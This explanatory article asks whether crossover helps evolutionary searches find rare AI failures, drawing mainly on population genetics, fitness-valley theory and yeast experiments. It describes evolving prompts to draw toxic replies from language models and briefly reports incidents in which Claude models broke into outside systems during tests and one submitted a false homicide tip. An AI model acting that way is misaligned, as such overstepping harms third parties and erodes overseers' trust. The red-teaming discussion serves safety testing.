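# Does recombination help evolutionary search find rare failures in AI systems?

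## What are fitness landscapes, recombination and the search for rare failures?

Recombination combines parts of two or more parents into a new genotype. Sexual organisms recombine their genes when they form eggs and sperm. Organisms that copy themselves depend for anything new on mutation, which is random change to the copy. Biologists have asked for about a century whether recombination lets a population adapt faster, and the answer depends heavily on how genes interact.

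Biologists ask whether recombination helps evolution, and the same question applies to evolutionary algorithms, which engineers modelled on it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, drops the worst and makes new candidates from the best by mutation or by recombination, which programmers usually call crossover. People who test AI systems use these algorithms to search for inputs on which a system fails. Some of those failures are very rare and every test takes time and computing power, so it matters whether crossover finds them in fewer tests than mutation alone.

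### Genotypes and landscapes

A genotype is the full description of one candidate. Real genomes are too long to write out, but strings of four letters, each 0 or 1, are enough to explain the ideas. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) uses this notation for real organisms. Each position, or site, stands for one possible mutation, with a 1 if the organism carries it and a 0 if it does not. So 0000 is the unmutated original, 0100 has only the second mutation, and 1111 has all four. Four sites give 16 genotypes, few enough to build and measure them all in a laboratory. But a single gene of 1,000 base pairs has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe.

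Fitness is the number that selection acts on, which in biology is reproductive success. It depends on the environment. For example, Szendro and colleagues review a landscape for four mutations in a malaria gene. Having all four mutations (1111) gives the greatest resistance to a drug, but not the fastest growth when the drug is absent.

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932, with a drawing of hills and valleys that is still used. The drawing makes it easy to describe evolution in terms of climbing, but it is a little misleading. A two-letter alphabet gives 16 four-letter strings, each with four neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and no flat map can place every string next to all its neighbours.

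The table below gives four small landscapes with invented fitness values. Only the first two sites vary.

| Genotype | Additive | Epistasis in size only | Sign epistasis | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 0100 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 1100 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 15 |

In the additive column, the first mutation adds 2 points and the second adds 3, whatever else the string contains, so the double mutant gains 5.

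Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genotype. In the next column, the second mutation adds 3 points to 0000 but 7 points to 1000. This difference in the size of the benefit doesn't restrict the order in which a population can acquire its mutations. As long as no mutation switches between helping and harming, four mutations can be acquired in any of 24 orders, with fitness rising at every step.

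Sign epistasis occurs when a mutation switches between harmful and helpful depending on which other mutations are present. In the fourth column, the second mutation lowers fitness from 10 to 9 on its own but raises it from 12 to 15 once the first is in place. A population that adds one mutation at a time, and only when it raises fitness, can therefore reach 1100 through 1000 but not through 0100. Szendro and colleagues cite a study of a virus that infects bacteria in which 6 of 18 pairs of individually helpful mutations showed significant sign epistasis.

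In the last column, each mutation lowers fitness alone, but the two together raise it. If changes at the third and fourth sites always lower fitness, then 0000 and 1100 are both local peaks, meaning that each is fitter than every genotype one mutation away. The less fit 1000 and 0100 form a fitness valley between them. A population at 0000 that can only move to fitter genotypes will stay at a fitness of 10, although 1100, two mutations away, has a fitness of 15.

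Geneticists call this double reversal reciprocal sign epistasis, and *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) gives it as a necessary condition for a landscape to have more than one peak. It is not sufficient, because with more sites a third mutation may provide a way around the valley. Srivastava and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a landscape with very many sites can have a single peak even though almost every pair of sites shows the reversal. The number of such pairs is therefore a poor guide to a landscape's ruggedness, meaning its number of local peaks, which reaches the thousands in some measured landscapes.

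### One generation of an evolutionary search

In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer describe the loop that nearly all evolutionary algorithms share. For example, the population could be four strings, each scored by the number of 1s it contains.

1. Score. The strings 1100, 0011, 1000 and 0000 get 2, 2, 1 and 0. That is four evaluations, an evaluation being one scored test.
2. Select. Keep 1100 and 0011 as parents.
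3. Mutate. Copy each parent and flip one letter at random. Say 1100 becomes 1110 and 0011 becomes 0001.
4. Cross over. Cut both parents after the second letter and swap the tails, which gives 1111 and 0000.
5. Score again. The four children get 3, 1, 4 and 0, for four more evaluations, and the best of them go on to the next round.

Crossover reached 1111 in one generation here. Mutating one letter per generation would have taken two, with a lucky change in each. Crossover added no new 1s, but it put all four of the parents' 1s into one child, which selection can then pick out. These parents were unusually well suited to crossover because their 1s lay in different halves. Even so, a cut after the first letter would have given 1011 and 0100, with scores of 3 and 1. Crossing 1100 with another copy of 1100 gives 1100 wherever the cut falls.

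Practical algorithms involve more randomness than this. A common selection method draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them as a parent, so a weak candidate sometimes gets through. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, evaluating candidates takes up 99% of the computation in most real problems, so it makes sense to compare mutation and crossover by the number of evaluations each one needs.

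### From organisms to prompts and driving scenarios

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system fail. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) does this by evolving questions that draw toxic replies from a language model. The prompt is the genotype, and the tested model's answer corresponds to the organism's body and behaviour. An outside judge, Google's Perspective API, rates the answer's toxicity between 0 and 1, and this score is the prompt's fitness. A generation is a batch of new prompts with their evaluations, and the program runs for 50 generations by default.

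A second language model writes the new prompts. To mutate a prompt, it might swap a word for a synonym, insert a negation, or translate the prompt into Hindi and back. To cross two prompts, it reads both and writes a child that draws on each. In one of Shelar and Desell's published examples, the child is just one parent's question followed by the other's.

Driving software can be tested the same way. The genotype can be a list of numbers that describe a traffic scene, such as the speed of the car in front and the moment a pedestrian steps out. A simulator runs the scene, and the fitness might be how close the car comes to a collision.

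The analogy with biology is closer for traffic scenes than for prompts. When two strings swap tails, the third site means the same thing in both parents, as does the third number in a traffic scene. Sentences have no such sites, so a blend of two prompts may lose whatever made either of them work. Researchers have long disagreed about whether crossover is useful. The inventors of genetic algorithms considered it the essential operator (an operator is any rule for making new candidates from old ones), while two rival schools left it out, and some of their members argued that it could do harm. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, the field settled on "problem-dependent": crossover is probably worth using where it is semantically meaningful for the problem, and otherwise mutation may be enough.

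Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can score high on one attempt and low on the next. Because ToxSearch scores each prompt once, a prompt's recorded fitness depends partly on luck.

### What makes a failure rare

A failure may be rare because only a tiny share of all prompts or scenarios can trigger it, or because it occurs only once in many attempts at the same input, even an ordinary one. Both can be true of the same failure.

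Researchers have studied each kind of rarity separately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the model always take its likeliest next word, so its reply to a given prompt never varies and only the choice of prompt is random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) holds the prompt fixed and samples many replies. It tests five models on 313 harmful requests they were trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its likeliest words. After 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge marked all these replies, and one false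 alarm among a request's 10,000 answers is enough to count that request as a failure, so the later figures may be somewhat high, but the share almost certainly does rise with repeated sampling.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability depends on both the prompt and the model. A failure's share of inputs, by contrast, also depends on which inputs are counted, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much that choice can change the rate. It reports four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three of them, or one in 47,000. A much wider scan, of some 481 million transcripts of all kinds,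 found the same four and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. All four came from tests built by a single outside partner, with an internet connection left open by mistake. When failures are rare overall but much more common in one group of inputs, as they were here, a search ought to beat random sampling, provided its scores help guide it towards that group.

Developers want to find such failures before release because models receive far more queries in use than in testing. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use handle billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens once a day on average at a million queries a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.) A test of 1,000 random queries would almost certainly miss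 it.

One response is to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of each test prompt, measure how the highest values grow with the size of the test set, and extend the trend. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the forecasts can only reflect the kinds of input in the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that, on a collection of toxic prompts from real conversations, the same sort of forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models tested. According to the paper, this can happen when a rare kind of input that was missing from the tests appears in use.

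A search can look for that missing kind, but by design it moves away from the inputs that people ordinarily send. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the kind of failures developers would like to catch, in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. Anthropic says all of these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

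### Average fitness and the rare genotype

Recombination can "help" by raising average fitness or by finding a peak that mutation alone would miss. The valley column of the table shows the difference. Crossing 0000 with 1100 by cutting after the first letter produces 1000 and 0100, which lowers average fitness from 12.5 to 7.5. Crossing 1000 with 0100 at the same place produces one child, 1100, that is the highest peak. A population climbing from 0000 by single mutations would never have reached it.

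One question is whether recombination raises the population's average fitness. In the simulations of *Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (2014), it did so for a while on rugged landscapes, but the populations without recombination then caught up and did better. For a tester, average fitness is the typical score in a batch, which can rise while the algorithm is only refining a trick it found long ago.

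The other question is whether recombination helps a search reach a particular rare genotype sooner. The measure is the number of evaluations before the first hit, regardless of how badly the rest of the batch scores. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) addresses a similar question for organisms, using simulations on measured landscapes to study how long a population takes to escape a local peak. Recombination generally lengthened the escape time, but under some conditions it could shorten it in populations with enough variety.

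## Why does sex speed up evolution when genes act independently?

An additive landscape has no valleys, so a population that only mutates will eventually reach the top. Recombination can't find anything that mutation would miss, but it can get the population there sooner. Geneticists have understood the main reason for this speedup since the 1930s.

### Two helpful mutations in separate lineages

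In the additive column of the earlier table, 0000 has a fitness of 10, the first mutation adds 2 points and the second adds 3. Suppose an asexual population consists entirely of 0000.

1. One individual acquires the first mutation. Its descendants, all 1000, have a fitness of 12 and start to spread.
2. Before they have taken over, a different individual, still 0000, acquires the second mutation. Its 0100 descendants have a fitness of 13 and spread too.
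3. The two lineages crowd out the original type and then compete with each other.
4. 0100 wins and 1000 dies out, although its mutation would have been worth 2 points to the winners as well.
5. The population now has to wait for the first mutation to happen again, this time in a 0100 individual.

A sexual population doesn't have to wait, because at step 3 a 1000 individual can mate with a 0100 individual. A cut after the first letter gives one 1100 child, with a fitness of 15. R. A. Fisher described this advantage in 1930 and Hermann Muller in 1932, so geneticists call it the Fisher–Muller effect. They call the wasteful contest between asexual lineages clonal interference.

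Sex speeds up evolution in this way only when two helpful mutations are spreading at the same time. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 5% needs roughly 400 generations to spread from one individual to everyone, which leaves plenty of time for a second to appear. In a very small population, or one where helpful mutations are very rare, the first has usually taken over or died out before the second arises, so there are no separate mutations for recombination to bring together.

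### Linkage disequilibrium and interference

Linkage disequilibrium measures how far two mutations are from being combined at random. For the first two sites it is

D = (share of individuals with both mutations) − (share with the first) × (share with the second).

Say the two lineages at step 3 are equally common. Half the population has each mutation, so random combination would put both in a quarter of individuals. Nobody has both, so D is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Random mating halves D in each generation if the two sites are free to separate, for instance because they lie on different chromosomes. One generation of it has this effect:

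| Genotype | Fitness | Share before mating | Share after mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 15 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0100 | 13 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1000 | 12 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0000 | 10 | 0% | 12.5% |

Average fitness is 12.5 in both columns. Recombination doesn't change the average on an additive landscape, because it makes poor combinations as often as good ones. But it raises the variance of fitness from 0.25 to 1.75, and selection depends on variance. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, the next round of selection raises the average by 0.14 instead of 0.02.

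Recombination pulls D towards zero from either side, so it can also slow adaptation when D is positive. In a population that is half 1100 and half 0000, D is +0.25, and mating breaks up the good combinations. Variance falls from 6.25 to 4.75, which slows selection. Recombination therefore speeds up adaptation only if helpful mutations tend to start out in different individuals.

Helpful mutations do tend to be in different genomes, for a reason that William Hill and Alan Robertson worked out in 1966. Chance puts some helpful mutations together in the same genome and others in different ones. When two land together, selection quickly spreads that lineage through the whole population, and the variation disappears. When they land in different genomes, the two lineages compete and slow each other's spread, so the variation lasts longer. Much of the variation still present therefore consists of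 helpful mutations in separate genomes.

Whitlock and colleagues (2016) define Hill–Robertson interference as interference between selection on linked mutations, which organisms tend to inherit together. In an asexual population the whole genome is linked, which causes clonal interference. They also simulated networks of genes whose interactions could evolve. Interference depends on population size, but the long-term advantage of sex in those populations didn't, so interference may not have been the only cause.

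### Harmful hitchhikers

Interference affects harmful mutations too. Suppose a mutation worth +5% arises in a cell that already carries one worth −2%. In an asexual lineage the two can't separate, so selection acts on their sum, about +3%. The lineage takes over, and every member of the population ends up with the harmful mutation. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. If the harmful mutation had been worth −6% instead, the lineage would have died out and the good mutation would have been lost.

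Recombination can move a good mutation into a genome without the bad one it was linked to. The geneticist Joel Peck called a good mutation in a genome full of harmful ones "a ruby in the rubbish". A bad mutation that spreads because it is linked to a good one is called a hitchhiker. The equivalent in an evolved prompt is a phrase that survives only because it is next to one that works.

### MacKay's estimate

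In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population gains up to roughly one bit of information per generation without recombination, but on the order of the square root of G bits with it, where G is the number of genes. In his model, each gene has a good version (1) and a bad one (0), so gaining one bit roughly means switching one gene from bad to good.

In the model, fitness is the number of good genes. Parents produce twice as many children as there are places, and the fitter half survive. If the children's fitness follows a bell curve, the survivors' average is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average for all the children. A population therefore improves faster when its children vary more in fitness, as long as they are no worse on average.

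Mutation is bad at this. If each child has x changed genes on average, the changes create a standard deviation of about √x. But they also lower the average, because once most genes are good, a random change is more likely to spoil a good gene than to repair a bad one. If a fraction f of the genes are good, the average child loses (2f − 1)x. The gain per generation is therefore roughly

0.8√x − (2f − 1)x.

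This expression doesn't depend on the length of the genome. When three-quarters of the genes are good, the best mutation rate is about 0.64 changes per child, and the gain is about a third of a gene per generation. Variation left over from earlier generations raises the gain to about half a gene. Adding more genes doesn't help, because more mutations do more damage.

Recombination doesn't lower the average. A child of two parents has, on average, the mean of their fitnesses, and it varies because each gene at which the parents differ is a coin toss. In a genome of 200 genes, three-quarters of them good, two parents typically differ at about 75. The sum of 75 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 4.3, and a longer genome gives more tosses. Under MacKay's assumptions, the gain settles at about

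0.62√(G f(1 − f)).

With 200 genes, three-quarters of them good, recombination adds 3.8 good genes per generation. With 20,000 genes and the same proportion good, it adds 38, while mutation alone still adds about half of one. Starting from a random population, where half the genes are good, recombination needs about 2.5√G generations to make nearly all G genes good, and mutation alone needs about G. For 200 genes, that is 36 generations with recombination and about 200 with mutation alone.

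These figures assume that genes contribute to fitness independently and that children draw each gene from either parent regardless of the genes next to it. They also assume that selection picks out the fitter half without error, and that the population starts with plenty of variation and is large enough not to lose the good version of a gene by chance. The rate is also per generation, whereas the expense of testing depends on the number of evaluations.

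The result looked wrong to some people because half the children die in each generation, and choosing which half survives seems to supply only one bit of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, made this argument and applied the limit to sexual populations too. An addendum to the post reports that simulations with sex didn't match the limit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts that the gain can grow with the square root of genome size under random mating and perfect selection. It says an earlier derivation of a stricter limit may have used assumptions that rule this case out.

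With 200 genes, half of them good, the good version of each gene becomes about 2.2 percentage points more common per generation. Across all 200 genes, these small changes add about 4.4 good genes to the average genome each generation.

### A simulation with 100 creatures

In *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, the newsletter writer Brian Potter (2026) simulates a model very close to MacKay's. It has 100 creatures with 200 genes each, and about half of each creature's genes start out good. In the asexual version every creature has two children, each gene has a 0.2% chance of flipping when a parent copies it, and the fittest 100 children form the next generation. In the sexual version the creatures pair up at random and each pair has four children, so both versions score 200 children per generation.

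The asexual population starts with a lot of variation but can't make much use of it. The best of 100 random creatures should have about 118 good genes. Its descendants can double in number every generation, so they fill the population within about seven generations, and any good genes found only in other creatures are lost. After that, progress depends on new mutations. At a mutation rate of 0.2% per gene, a child of a parent with 150 good genes loses 0.3 of them on average and gains 0.1 new ones.

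Potter shows this drag most clearly with a longer genome of 1,000 genes and a mutation rate of 2%, or 20 changes per child. At generation 50, the children were less fit on average than their parents, and removing the worse half raised the average to barely above where it had started. In the original version, fitness rose steadily, and whether it reached the maximum of 200 depended on the mutation rate.

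The sexual population can improve much further from the same starting genes. At almost every gene, around 50 of the 100 creatures have the good version, so recombination could produce a creature with all 200 good versions without any new mutations, even if no starting creature comes close. MacKay's formula gives an initial gain of 4.4 genes per generation for these settings. Potter points out that the simulation leaves out interactions between genes, and the result depends heavily on that simplification.

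### Yeast that can reproduce either way

Real organisms don't satisfy MacKay's assumptions, but yeast comes close enough to test the basic prediction, because the same strain can reproduce with or without sex. McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, evolved 6 sexual and 12 asexual populations for about 1,000 generations. Each population had an effective size of about 100,000 cells and descended from a single clone, so nearly all of its variation had to come from new mutations. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations, 11 times in all, and grew asexually in between.

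The sexual populations gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones. Each sexual population combined two subpopulations, one of each mating type, so it might have benefited from being larger. To check this, McDonald and colleagues evolved asexual populations that also consisted of two subpopulations, mixed every 90 generations but unable to mate. These adapted no faster than ordinary asexual populations. The team also found no sign that the conditions used to induce mating had changed the mutation rate or favoured one group.

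To find out why sex helped, they sequenced four sexual and four asexual populations every 90 generations and followed an average of 44 new mutations in each. They could detect only mutations that reached a frequency of about 10%. In the asexual populations, mutations rose and fell together in groups, as clonal interference predicts. Some groups spread at first, then died out when a better one overtook them. In the sexual populations, each mutation rose or fell largely independently of the others.

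Selection in the asexual populations also distinguished poorly between mutations. Once a mutation was common enough to detect, it was about equally likely to take over whether or not it changed a protein, even though mutations that leave proteins unchanged usually matter much less. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations took over, and nearly all of those that did changed a protein.

McDonald and colleagues then measured how individual mutations affected fitness. They crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor, which spread each mutation across many genetic backgrounds, and tracked the mix for 70 generations. They also rebuilt a few mutations one at a time. Clearly harmful mutations had hitchhiked to fixation in asexual populations, and Michael Desai said in Harvard Magazine's *Why evolution favors sex* that this effect was stronger than theory had predicted. The team found no such mutations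 in the sexual populations. A mutation in the gene MET2 had taken over one sexual population despite being harmful in the ancestor, but it was helpful in the evolved yeast, so the genes weren't entirely independent even in this experiment.

It's less clear whether sex helps mainly by joining good mutations or by removing bad ones. McDonald and colleagues saw both effects. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, had attributed the benefit to separating good mutations from bad ones, after a yeast experiment with 300 generations and 11 rounds of sex. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, which measured the first effects of sex on fitness directly, found that joining good mutations was most likely the main mechanism. It suggests that joining may matter most early and removing harmful mutations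 later. That seems plausible, since harmful mutations that spread alongside good ones need time to build up, but none of these experiments settles the question.

Desai's laboratory returned to the question in an April 2026 *Science* paper led by Shreyas Pai and Parris Humphrey. *The why behind sex* (Powell, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, reports that the team followed a dozen initially identical yeast populations for 960 generations. Some populations reproduced sexually, but only in one generation out of every 100. In a constant, favourable environment, these populations gained 8% in fitness over their ancestor, about 40% more than the 5.7% gained by the asexual ones.

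The team also compared the yeast in four altered environments (saltier, hotter, less acidic and lower in phosphate), where the sexual populations were 2% to 5.6% fitter than the asexual ones. Powell attributes part of this gap to hitchhikers. A mutation that does little harm in one environment can become harmful in another, and an asexual population has no good way to get rid of it. The preprint *Sex decreases the pleiotropic costs of local adaptation* reports that asexual lineages became specialists as these hitchhikers accumulated, while sexual lineages stayed more general.

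Desai told Harvard Magazine that the 2016 experiments didn't yet explain why sex is so widespread despite its drawbacks. Organisms have to find mates, and in many species only half of them can bear young. An evolutionary search avoids most of these drawbacks, since scoring a child takes one evaluation whether it was made by crossover or mutation.

### When sex made no measurable difference

The advantage doesn't always appear. In an experiment with diploid yeast, which has two copies of each gene, sexual and asexual populations showed no detectable difference in how fast they adapted to a fluctuating environment, though the experiment could have missed a small one. Sex did change which mutations succeeded. Only the sexual populations evolved high-fitness mutations in parallel, and parallel evolution is a sign of adaptation.

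Part of the explanation was that some mutations helped most when a cell had one mutated copy and one normal copy. An asexual cell passes this pairing on intact, so a whole population can come to have it. When two such cells mate, on average only half of their offspring inherit one copy of each kind, while a quarter get two mutated copies and a quarter get none. Sex therefore kept breaking up the best pairing, and these mutations stayed rarer in the sexual populations. The two copies of the gene were interacting, and the theory for independent genes assumes they don't, so this isn't strong evidence against the Fisher–Muller effect. A prompt or a traffic scene has only one copy of each part, so this problem doesn't arise in a search for failures.

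The yeast experiments also provide little evidence about how much recombination is best. Both of the Desai laboratory's experiments compared no sex with roughly one sexual generation in a hundred. Many evolutionary algorithms use crossover in every generation, and the experiments didn't test whether recombining that often would have helped the yeast more or less. Parée and Teotonio (2024), in *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, conclude that sex can speed up adaptation compared with no sex, but that the benefits of more frequent sex are less clear, especially where epistasis makes some combinations of genes worth keeping together.

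## Does the advantage survive when genes interact?

In simulations on landscapes with valleys, recombination has sped evolution up, slowed it down, or done first one and then the other. Most of these results fit a pattern in which recombination helps a population while it is still climbing and hinders it once it reaches a local peak.

### Making and breaking a pair of mutations

In the valley column of the earlier table, the original 0000 has a fitness of 10 and the double mutant 1100 has 15. Suppose one 1100 appears in a large population of 0000. It has 1.5 times as many offspring as the others, so without recombination its descendants have a good chance of taking over. With recombination, its mate is almost certainly 0000. If every child takes each site from either parent at random, mating halves the expected number of 1100 individuals. Their expected number is therefore multiplied by 1.5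 × 0.5 = 0.75 each generation, and the combination soon disappears.

The recombination rate, r, is the chance that a child gets the two sites from different parents. It is 0.5 for random mixing and close to 0 for neighbouring sites on a chromosome. If the double mutant is fitter than the common type by a proportion s, it can spread from a single copy only when (1 + s)(1 − r) is greater than 1. Here s is 0.5, so r must be below one-third. For the small advantages that biologists usually study, r must be below roughly s.

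Recombination also makes double mutants, by crossing 1000 with 0100. Suppose each single mutation arises at a rate μ and lowers fitness by a proportion δ. Each kind of single mutant then levels off at about μ/δ of the population, where selection removes them as fast as mutation supplies them. In a population of N individuals, mutation makes about 2Nμ²/δ new double mutants per generation on average, and recombination makes about Nrμ²/δ², where r is the recombination rate between the two sites. Recombination therefore makes more when r is greater than 2δ. If single mutants are 1% less fit and the sites recombine freely (r = 1/2), it makes 25 times as many as mutation does.

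A population should therefore cross the valley fastest at some intermediate rate of recombination, which Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) calculated in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*. When the recombination rate r is below s, a new double mutant has a chance of roughly s − r of founding a lineage that takes over. The speed of crossing then depends on r(s − r), which is largest at r = s/2.

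In one of their examples, a population of 100 million had to cross a very shallow valley, in which each single mutant was 0.005% less fit and the double mutant was 5% fitter. At the best recombination rate, the population crossed about 20 times sooner than without recombination. At higher rates it took up to about 200 times longer. In another example, with a population of 100,000 and single mutants that were effectively neutral, recombination changed the crossing time by only a factor of about two.

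The long delays occur because the double mutant can't spread as a unit when r is well above s. Its two mutations have to become common separately, so that carriers of one often mate with carriers of the other. A mutation gains s when it is with its partner and loses δ when it isn't, so it spreads only if the partner's share of the population is above about δ/s. Below that share, both mutations have to become more common by chance, despite selection against them.

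The expected wait grows roughly as e raised to the power Nδ²/s. In the example with the 200-fold delay, the exponent is 5. A population ten times larger would have an exponent of 50 and wait more than 10¹⁹ times as long. Larger asexual populations, by contrast, usually cross sooner. When the exponent is well below 1, because the population is small or the valley is shallow, frequent recombination makes little difference.

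Weissman and colleagues point out that recombination may still increase the total number of valleys crossed. It does the most harm at deep valleys, which asexual populations rarely cross anyway, and helps at shallower ones. Their results are for a single well-mixed population, and a population split into groups may behave differently.

These crossing times also assume that the double mutant has to start taking over the population, as it does in biology. A tester can often drop this requirement, because the program records every score and a failure only has to appear once. If a failure needs exactly two changes, it doesn't matter if crossover breaks them up in the next generation, and the first hit should come sooner if crossover combines single mutants more often. Break-up does matter if 1100 is a step towards something rarer, because the search then has to keep it long enough to build on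 it. Many evolutionary algorithms give such a step some protection by copying their best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

### Valleys more than two mutations wide

Recombination breaks up fit combinations, and this is a bigger problem when the fitness valley is wider. Zanini and Neher (2012) introduced *FFPopSim*, a program for simulating large populations, and used a four-site valley as an example. The population had 10 billion members, and genotype 1111 was 1% fitter than 0000. The 14 intermediate genotypes were each 0.001% less fit than 0000. Crossing the valley became "essentially impossible" once the total recombination rate exceeded the 1% fitness benefit, at least when mutations were rare.

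The program's documentation, the Max Planck Institute's *Valley Crossing*, explains that recombination can speed up valley crossing until it destroys good combinations more often than it creates them. The example uses recombination rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 between neighbouring sites. Four sites have three gaps, so the total rate across them passes 1% when the rate per gap is about 0.0033.

Evolutionary algorithms often recombine far more than this. If a child takes each site from either parent at random, a 1111 parent whose mate is 0000 passes on all four 1s to one child in 16. In a population of constant size, the average individual has two children, so a rare 1111 would need 16, eight times the average, to maintain its numbers. A search that keeps the better half of its candidates gives the best of them only about twice the average number of children. Cutting the string at one random point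 does less damage if the four sites are close together in a long string, because most cuts then miss them.

A population is more likely to cross the valley if the mutations it needs are already common when it gets there. Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, modelled mutations that do very little harm until the environment changes. Because selection against them is weak before the change, some become fairly common. Afterwards each is harmful alone, but a particular combination may be helpful. That combination starts closer to the share of the population it needs to spread.

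The model populations were still less likely to cross a given valley if it was wider. But there are many more wide valleys, since 100 mutations can form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. After accounting for this, Trotter and colleagues found that populations could cross wide valleys frequently. The result depends on their assumption that the chance of a random combination being a peak doesn't fall very steeply as combinations get larger.

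In *Impacts of epistasis, recombination, and genome architecture on population recovery*, Wirtz, Lee and Chevin (2026) modelled populations that already had the variation they needed after a drastic change of habitat. Higher recombination rates pulled these populations towards unfit intermediate genotypes and kept them on long plateaus, during which their numbers could fall sharply. A population could recover faster if a few individuals already carried a fused chromosome that kept the helpful mutations together.

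### Two landscapes from a mould

Real landscapes can have several valleys, and their arrangement affects what recombination does. *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* used strains of a common mould, *Aspergillus niger*, with every combination of five harmful mutations. Two overlapping sets of five mutations gave two landscapes with 32 genotypes each. Some of the mutations left the mould unable to make an amino acid it needs. The study measured each strain's fitness by how fast its colony spread.

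The unmutated genotype, 00000, was the fittest on both landscapes. The first had three other local peaks and the second had two. The team measured each strain only twice, so some of these peaks may be due to measurement error, but the simulations treat them all as real.

The simulated populations started with all five mutations and had to lose them. On the second landscape, an infinitely large asexual population first moved to the local peak 10110 and then escaped to 00000. One of the genotypes it could escape through was 10000, which is two changes from the local peak and one from 00000. In a sexual population at this peak, a rare 10000 individual mates mostly with 10110. If the sites recombine freely, half of their children are 10100 or 10010, and both are less fit than the peak.

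Recombination never helped an infinite population on this landscape. A formula for two sites predicted that recombination would start to block escape from the local peak at a rate of about 0.04, which agreed reasonably well with the simulations. At rates of 0.1 or more, the population stayed on that peak. Finite populations gained a little from recombination during the first climb but lost more during the escape.

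On the first landscape, recombination delayed the population's departure from its first local peak. But under some conditions it let the population skip a second peak, where the asexual population stopped, and reach 00000 sooner. This happened only in narrow ranges of the recombination rate, for example between 0.08 and 0.12 at one mutation rate, and only with a large supply of mutations.

### When recombination wins despite the interactions

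In an infinite population, every genotype is present almost from the start, which removes much of the Fisher–Muller effect. *The Effect of Bacterial Recombination on Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (Moradigaravand and Engelstädter, 2012) compared infinite and finite populations on the same landscapes.

Their landscapes have four sites, and fitness generally rises from 0000 to 1111, but up to ten of the 14 genotypes in between have very low fitness, which blocks some of the routes. The populations started at 0000, and adaptation time was how long 1111 took to take over almost completely. In infinite populations, recombination increased this time on most landscapes, and the delay was longer on average when there were more low-fitness genotypes. In finite populations, tested on a random sample of 150 landscapes, recombination usually reduced the time.

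The benefit was larger in smaller populations, except in those so small that helpful mutations no longer overlapped in time. The type of recombination may also have helped. These simulated populations behave like bacteria that take up DNA for one site at a time, and the recombination rates were fairly low. Recombination was therefore much less likely to break up a good combination than if every child mixed two whole genomes.

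*Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1* (Moradigaravand, Kouyos and colleagues, 2014) found a clear benefit from recombination on a much larger landscape. The landscape came from an earlier project, which measured how well viruses from 70,081 samples replicated in the laboratory and used the results to estimate the effects of 1,857 single mutations and 257,536 pairs of mutations. The simulations began with identical copies of a reference virus and ran for 100 generations.

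Recombination raised average fitness faster under a wide range of conditions. The benefit increased with the recombination rate and with population size throughout the ranges tested. It was smaller at very high mutation rates, probably because several helpful mutations then often arise in the same genome without recombination.

The interactions even seemed to increase the benefit, because recombination helped less when the researchers scaled them down. This may be because helpful mutations in the evolving populations mostly had a smaller combined benefit than the sum of their separate benefits. In that case, selection makes linkage disequilibrium negative, and recombination speeds up adaptation. Or the interactions may have made selection stronger, which increased clonal interference. Moradigaravand and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

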